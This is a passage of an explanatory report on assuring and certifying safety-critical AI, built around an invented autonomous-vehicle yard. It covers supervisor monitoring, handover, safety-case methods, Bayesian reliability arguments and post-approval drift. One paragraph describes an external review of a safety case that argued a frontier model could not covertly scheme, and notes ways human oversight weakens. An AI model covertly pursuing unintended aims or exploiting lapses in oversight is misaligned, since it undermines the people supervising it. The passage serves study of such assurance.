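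The yard's two-state model shows how much this matters. The supervisor is distracted 20% of the time and misses 60% of the AI's failures then, compared with 2% when attentive, which gives an overall miss rate of 13.6%. Suppose that a camera recognises 90% of the distracted time and stops the vehicles until the supervisor is attentive again. While the vehicles are moving, the miss rate falls to:

(0.80 × 2% + 0.02 × 60%) / 0.82 ≈ 3.4%

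If the supervisor spends half of the distracted time looking at the right screen but thinking about something else, the camera can recognise only the other half, and the miss rate is about 9%. Inserted recordings of AI failures, which the owner could already use to measure performance, would also work as a behaviour monitor for this kind of distraction. At one recording per supervisor per week, they would reveal a decline in performance over months but not a ten-minute lapse in attention.

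### What happens after the monitor trips

A monitor improves safety only if the response it triggers works. Adelard expects control to usually pass to a person, and the ASTM standard allows a human to act as the recovery function. Relying on a person is hard to reconcile with the requirement that recovery functions meet a high assurance level, because no development process can guarantee that a pilot will be alert.

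Handing control to a person when the AI fails assumes that the person is ready, but long periods of uneventful supervision make people less ready. The conditions that trip the monitor may also be difficult for the person. Suppose that the yard's light sensor gave control to the supervisor instead of stopping the vehicle, and that the AI's braking was disabled in remote-driving mode, as in the hazard analysis. The supervisor misses 25% of obstacles in poor light, so over 960 handovers, about 240 obstacles a year would go unhandled, compared with 20 without the sensor. The supervisor might do better when driving slowly than when watching, but the owner would have to test that before relying on it.

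A stop that needs no human avoids this problem. The vehicle stops first and then asks for help, so a slow reply causes a delay rather than a collision. Cars under UN Regulation 157 ask for help first and stop afterwards, so they depend on detecting a problem early. To claim an automatic stop as a protection, the applicant has to show that the brakes work without the AI or the network connection, and that the vehicle can safely remain wherever it stops.

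The second condition often fails outside a yard. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A reactor can shut down automatically, but completing the shutdown safely may require expert operators.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its recovery function has to keep flying it or bring it down where it will do little harm. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center that ends its flight automatically if it leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. This is acceptable only because nobody is on board and the ground below is nearly empty. They also describe a light aircraft with a learning autopilot, where a conventional recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can disconnect the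 autopilot or take the controls.

Recovery also has to work from whatever state the failure leaves the system in. On the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, the crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft stayed out of trim. A designer who relies on disconnecting the AI in flight must show that a pilot, or another automatic system, can recover the aircraft from the worst state the AI could leave it in.

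## Arguing the safety case and keeping it valid after approval

The yard's owner now has trial results for the AI, tests of the supervisors and a light sensor that stops the vehicles. The certifier still needs an argument connecting all this to the target of at most 1 unhandled obstacle in 100,000 encounters. Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. The claim that the applicant wants the certifier to accept goes at the top, lower claims break it into checkable parts, and each branch ends in evidence. At each split, the applicant has to explain why the lower claims together establish the higher one. For example, showing that the AI and the supervisor are each reliable isn't enough to show that the pair is reliable, because they may often fail together.

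### A short case for the yard

Suppose the owner chooses this design, invented like the rest of the example. The vehicles travel at 2 metres per second, which leaves the supervisor 3.5 seconds to respond. The light sensor runs at its most sensitive setting and stops the vehicles about 10,900 times a year. Before each restart, a short-range laser scanner with conventional software checks that nobody is within a metre of the vehicle. The top claim is that, in this yard and within these limits, at most 1 obstacle in 100,000 goes unhandled.

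| Part of the case | Claim | Main evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Misses about 20 obstacles a year in good light and 80 in poor light | Trials on unseen recordings, weighted by how often each light occurs | Machines that arrived after the trials |
| Supervisor | Can see an obstacle and stop the vehicle within 3.5 seconds | Staged failures with each of the five people on the rota | The last hour of a night shift |
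| Dependence (weakest) | The supervisor overlooks 1.52% of the AI's misses in good light and 40% in poor light | Recordings of real AI misses, inserted into ordinary shifts | A shared cause of failure other than poor light |
| Monitor | The sensor stops the vehicle before 99% of the AI's misses in poor light | Recordings of real misses, including low sun | Dirt on the sensor |
| Residual risk | At most 1 restart in 30,000 sends a vehicle towards a person, and the yearly total stays below 1 | The scanner's test record and the sum below | No margin for error in any figure |

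The yearly total adds the misses in good light, the misses in poor light and the bad restarts:

20 × 1.52% + 80 × 1% × 40% + 10,900 / 30,000 ≈ 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.98

The dependence claim is the weakest because so little evidence can be collected for it. In good light the AI misses only about 20 obstacles a year, so after a year of recording the owner has about 20 real misses to show the supervisors. If they catch all 20, the owner can claim with 95% confidence only that they overlook fewer than 14% of such misses. Up to 2.8 obstacles a year could therefore go unhandled in good light alone.

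A second shared cause, such as the display labelling a crouching worker as a pallet, would invalidate the claim. If such labels accompany 2 of the 20 misses and supervisors believe them half the time, one more obstacle a year goes unhandled and the total is nearly twice the target. The owner could remove the labels from the display, which would cost much less than proving that supervisors ignore them.

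### Methods for building the argument

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that guide applicants through this work. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component. It starts from the safety requirements that the wider system places on that component, then goes through the component's own requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage supplies an argument pattern that the developer fills in with evidence. In the yard, AMLAS would organise the evidence for the AI's miss rate but would add little about the supervisor.

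SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the system around the component. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* describes eight stages covering the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone in it. They include identifying hazardous scenarios, defining how the system should operate safely and planning for conditions outside its domain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain why this wider view matters for automated driving, where an open environment and AI together produce complex behaviour that creates uncertainty in the assurance process. York has since combined AMLAS, SACE and a method for ethical arguments into the BIG Argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents it as a whole-system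 approach to AI safety cases.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, specifies what a safety case should contain. It lists hazards, design topics and common mistakes that the applicant must address or justify leaving out, and it requires independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for road tests. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the yard's owner could use its lists, but they contain little about how often a supervisor catches the AI's errors.

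Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Beside each claim, the applicant records any defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim might be false, and must then refute each one, change the design, or accept it openly as residual risk. Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Supervisors would have a 74% chance of catching all 20 recorded misses if they overlook 1.52% of such misses, and a 36% chance if they overlook 5%. A perfect score therefore favours the owner's claim by only about two to one.

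The applicant also has to decide how much credit to take for the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from cases that rely wholly on the AI's own good behaviour to cases that rely only on the guards around it. The yard's case combines the two, taking full credit for the AI's record in good light but none during restarts, when the case relies on the scanner instead.

### The bias towards finding a system safe

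Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long criticised safety cases because they ask engineers to show that a system is safe. People who set out to prove something tend to look for evidence that supports it and explain away the rest. In a safety case, commercial pressure adds to this confirmation bias.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the British inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk before the accident.

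Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy is to build opposition into the process. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own evidence, that the system is not safe enough. In 2026, outside reviewers tried this on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that the argument relied on human oversight without specifying what this involved, and that automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure could weaken it.

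As well as independence, reviewers need time, access to the evidence and a reason to look for faults. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, who endorsed it without examining it properly. In the yard, the certifier could pay someone to argue that a vehicle will hit a worker within a year, and require the owner to answer each point in writing before approval.

### Starting small

The yard's case is too weak for unrestricted approval, but the owner could ask for permission to run a few vehicles for a limited time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this confidence bootstrapping in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Limited confidence justifies limited operation, and if nothing goes wrong, that record justifies a little more operation.

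Aviation already relies partly on evidence gathered in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that an authority certifying a new airliner needs only enough evidence to cover perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying, rather than the type's whole service life. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

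A clean pilot can mislead, however. The yard's fleet meets 10,000 obstacles in about five weeks. If the true joint failure rate is still 2 in 10,000, as it was before the owner added the sensor, the probability of seeing no failure in that time is:

(1 − 0.0002)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

A fleet exactly at the target would complete the pilot without a failure about 90% of the time. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely beforehand should therefore be about 87% confident in the lower one after a pilot with no failures. That may be enough to continue with restrictions, but not to remove them. The pilot also gives little information about rates in between. A fleet with a rate of 3 in 100,000, three times the target, would show no failure 74% of the time.

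Bishop and colleagues' method limits each stage according to the chance of an accident during it. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a simple automated crane has no design fault that could cause an accident, and assume the worst about the other 10%. If the next stage is as long as the accident-free record so far, the chance of an accident during it is at most 2.6%. If it is ten times as long, the maximum rises to 7.3%. The confidence horizon is the point up to which the risk stays acceptable. A larger fleet reaches it sooner, so Bishop and colleagues tie the rate at which a company adds vehicles to the evidence it has collected.

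The yard's owner cannot claim that the AI is free of faults. Even at the target rate, there is nearly a 10% chance of at least one unhandled obstacle in every 10,000 encounters, so the early stages need dummies or barriers instead of people walking around. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing for new technologies where some failures are tolerable, but not where a failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society.

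### How much a clean record is worth

Assessors use Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief with new observations, to calculate how much failure-free operation adds to earlier evidence. A textbook calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify all those numbers. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, and when there are few or no failures to observe, the choice of curve may determine the result.

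Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in a million". The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what that worst case looks like. After n encounters without failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

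θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the failure rate that the developers aimed for, and θ is the confidence, before operation, that they achieved it. The formula assumes that if they missed ε, the true rate is only just worse than p. Operation is least likely to expose a system that breaks the claim so narrowly.

Suppose the yard wants 95% confidence in its target of 1 in 100,000, and its developers aimed for 1 in a million.

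| Confidence beforehand that they achieved 1 in a million | Failure-free encounters needed | Time for the yard's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 83,000 | 10 months |
| 50% | about 327,000 | 3.3 years |
| 10% | about 571,000 | 5.7 years |

The ordinary calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires about 300,000 encounters. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles. Zhao and colleagues' requires 69 million if assessors are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if they are only 10% confident.

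The ten-month figure would not apply to the yard, because its safety case predicts 0.98 unhandled obstacles in 100,000, which is almost the same as the target. With so small a margin, the owner would still need about 3.7 million encounters, or 37 years, even with 90% prior confidence. Adding a layer of protection would therefore shorten the wait far more than enlarging the fleet.

A single failure also raises the testing requirement in the first row of the table from 83,000 encounters to about 765,000, assuming that no system of this kind could plausibly fail less often than once in 100 million encounters. After a failure, the worst-case assumption is that a system meeting its goal would be almost perfect. Such a system would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the goal has not been met. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated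 Tests*, likewise found that each further failure requires much more testing. They also found that if successive trials may be related, an assessor who begins with too little confidence can end up less confident after a long run of successes. One possible reason is that the successes may show only that the trials resembled each other.

The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unsaid, but it takes θ at face value. A developer who writes 90% when the evidence supports 50% will get a dangerously short trial. This matters most at the start, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show by including the chance that the safety case is simply wrong. Suppose the certifier is 90% sure of the yard's case and thinks that, if it is wrong, the rate is still 20 in 100,000. The expected rate is then:

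0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 20/100,000 = 2.9/100,000

Most of this risk comes from the 10% doubt, so proving a lower rate for the case where the argument is right would hardly reduce the risk. Bishop and colleagues suggest that regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, which would give θ some basis in experience.

Strigini (2025) recommends backup claims as well. If an applicant is 90% sure of a rate of 1 in 10 million but can guarantee only 1 in 100 if that claim is false, the combined figure is about 1 in 1,000. If a separate argument shows that the rate would be no worse than 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is false, the combined figure improves to about 1 in 100,000. He points out that safety analyses often already contain unused material for such a claim.

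### What goes out of date

All of this evidence describes one version of the AI in one setting, working with people as they were during the tests. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so the old version's record can't be carried over unchanged to a new one, though it is still useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that is updated after driving 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support its safety claim. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further fatality-free miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the old version also had strong evidence from its design, and 80% confidence that the new version is no worse is a weaker starting point.

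The same question arises when the surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car tested in winter and then used in summer, where assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The yard's case would be harder, because its nights get longer and there is no reason to expect winter to be as safe.

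Other changes are gradual. Lenses get scratched, new machines arrive and drivers start parking in different places, so the inputs drift away from those in the trials. An AI that kept learning in service could adapt to these changes, and Adelard considers this particularly useful when inputs change slowly. But such an AI would be much harder to certify than a frozen model, which becomes outdated between updates.

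People also change in ways that a short trial cannot reveal. Doctors who use AI every day may lose some of the skill they need when it fails or is absent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

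The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients differed between the two periods. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total against 795, which may have left doctors hurried or tired. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. If the AI helps doctors, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that conditions had become harder. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. The result is a good reason to test unaided performance at intervals, but it does not show how much skill a supervisor will lose.

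Tesla's Autopilot is an example of a joint system that a regulator tried to correct after millions of people had begun using it. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. It reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

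In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them a software update with stronger warnings and checks on the driver. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It cited crashes in updated cars and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The second investigation was still open at the end of 2025. The crash counts cannot be converted into a rate because NHTSA could not establish how far people had driven with Autopilot on or how many crashes had gone unreported. Autopilot, which people could learn to trust too much, stayed in use for more than two years between the first investigation and the first general correction.

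### Noticing that a claim has stopped being true

UL 4600 calls for developers to monitor their claims with safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures something in operation, has a threshold, and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and someone has to act. Accidents are lagging indicators, which appear only after the harm. Leading indicators, such as near misses or a rise in supervisors' response times, may give earlier warning, but someone has to show that they are related to accidents.

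The yard can't wait for joint failures to reveal a problem, since it expects only about one a year. The most useful near misses to track are obstacles that the AI missed and the supervisor caught. In good light, there should be about 20 of these a year, or fewer than two a month. The owner might investigate any month with five or more. That threshold would cause a false alarm about once every three years and would take about four months on average to detect a doubling of the AI's miss rate. A lower threshold would detect the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

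The records need enough detail to support the claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) warns that a log may record that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. The paper found that reliability estimates from such records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. The yard has the same problem each time a supervisor stops a vehicle early, because nobody sees whether the AI would have braked half a second later. An engineer has to replay the recorded camera data through the AI, which gives only an estimate of what would have happened.

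Tesla's records had a cruder gap. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data from crashes severe enough to fire an airbag or tighten the seat belts, and that airbags fire in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Aviation does better by requiring airlines to report serious incidents as well as accidents. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen throughout the decades such schemes have operated, though many other things improved in that time. Near-miss reporting also depends on trust. If the yard's manager disciplines supervisors for late stops, reported near misses will fall and the indicator will look reassuring.

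### Approving changes in advance

A developer who finds a problem needs to fix it without waiting years for a new approval. American law lets medical device manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. It also includes a risk assessment. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The device must keep its intended use, and any change outside the plan goes back to the FDA.

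The yard's plan might allow retraining every three months on new images, with release only if the new version misses no more obstacles than the old one on a reserved test set. An update that passes this test could still make the joint system worse. Suppose an update halves the AI's misses in good light from 20 to 10 a year. The remaining ten may be harder for anyone to see, and a supervisor who encounters fewer errors may watch less closely. If supervisors now overlook 5% of them instead of 1.52%, the number of obstacles missed by both the AI and the supervisor in good light rises from 0.3 to 0.5 a year. The plan therefore also needs a test with supervisors after each update.

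*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) goes further and proposes replacing the single approval with a list of permitted uses, each tied to a context, which regulators and designers revise as they learn. One example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. Regulators might allow it in a suburb, where the signal is good, before a city, where tall buildings block the signal and it could land on a delivery robot.

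Testing has three stages, and a system can return to an earlier one. Designers first test models and software in the laboratory. They then test the real system under close control, looking for conditions in which it fails. Finally, ordinary users operate it within its permitted uses while the designers monitor it. Bakirtzis and colleagues stress that some problems appear only at this point, when untrained people expect something different from what the system does. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) develops the same idea, with autonomy and scope increasing gradually as evidence accumulates.

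One objection is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their scheme to drug approval, in which the FDA allows limited use first and broader use later. But people in a drug trial consent, usually hope to benefit, and can leave, whereas the woman killed by Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. The developer gains from each extension of the permitted uses, but most of the harm from a mistaken extension would fall on strangers.

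Supporters of staged approval can answer that static approval has the same problem in a less visible form. The Boeing 737 MAX was fully certified when its passengers were unknowingly testing an assumption about pilots. Delay also does harm if human drivers would have caused more deaths in the meantime. These points justify staged approval only if permissions can be narrowed as well as widened. A regulator would need to set the risk limit for each stage in advance, see the developer's records directly, and be able to withdraw a permission as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. In the yard, employees could learn about the trial and refuse to work near the vehicles. Visiting lorry drivers couldn't reasonably do either, so a fence should separate them from the vehicles during the first stages.
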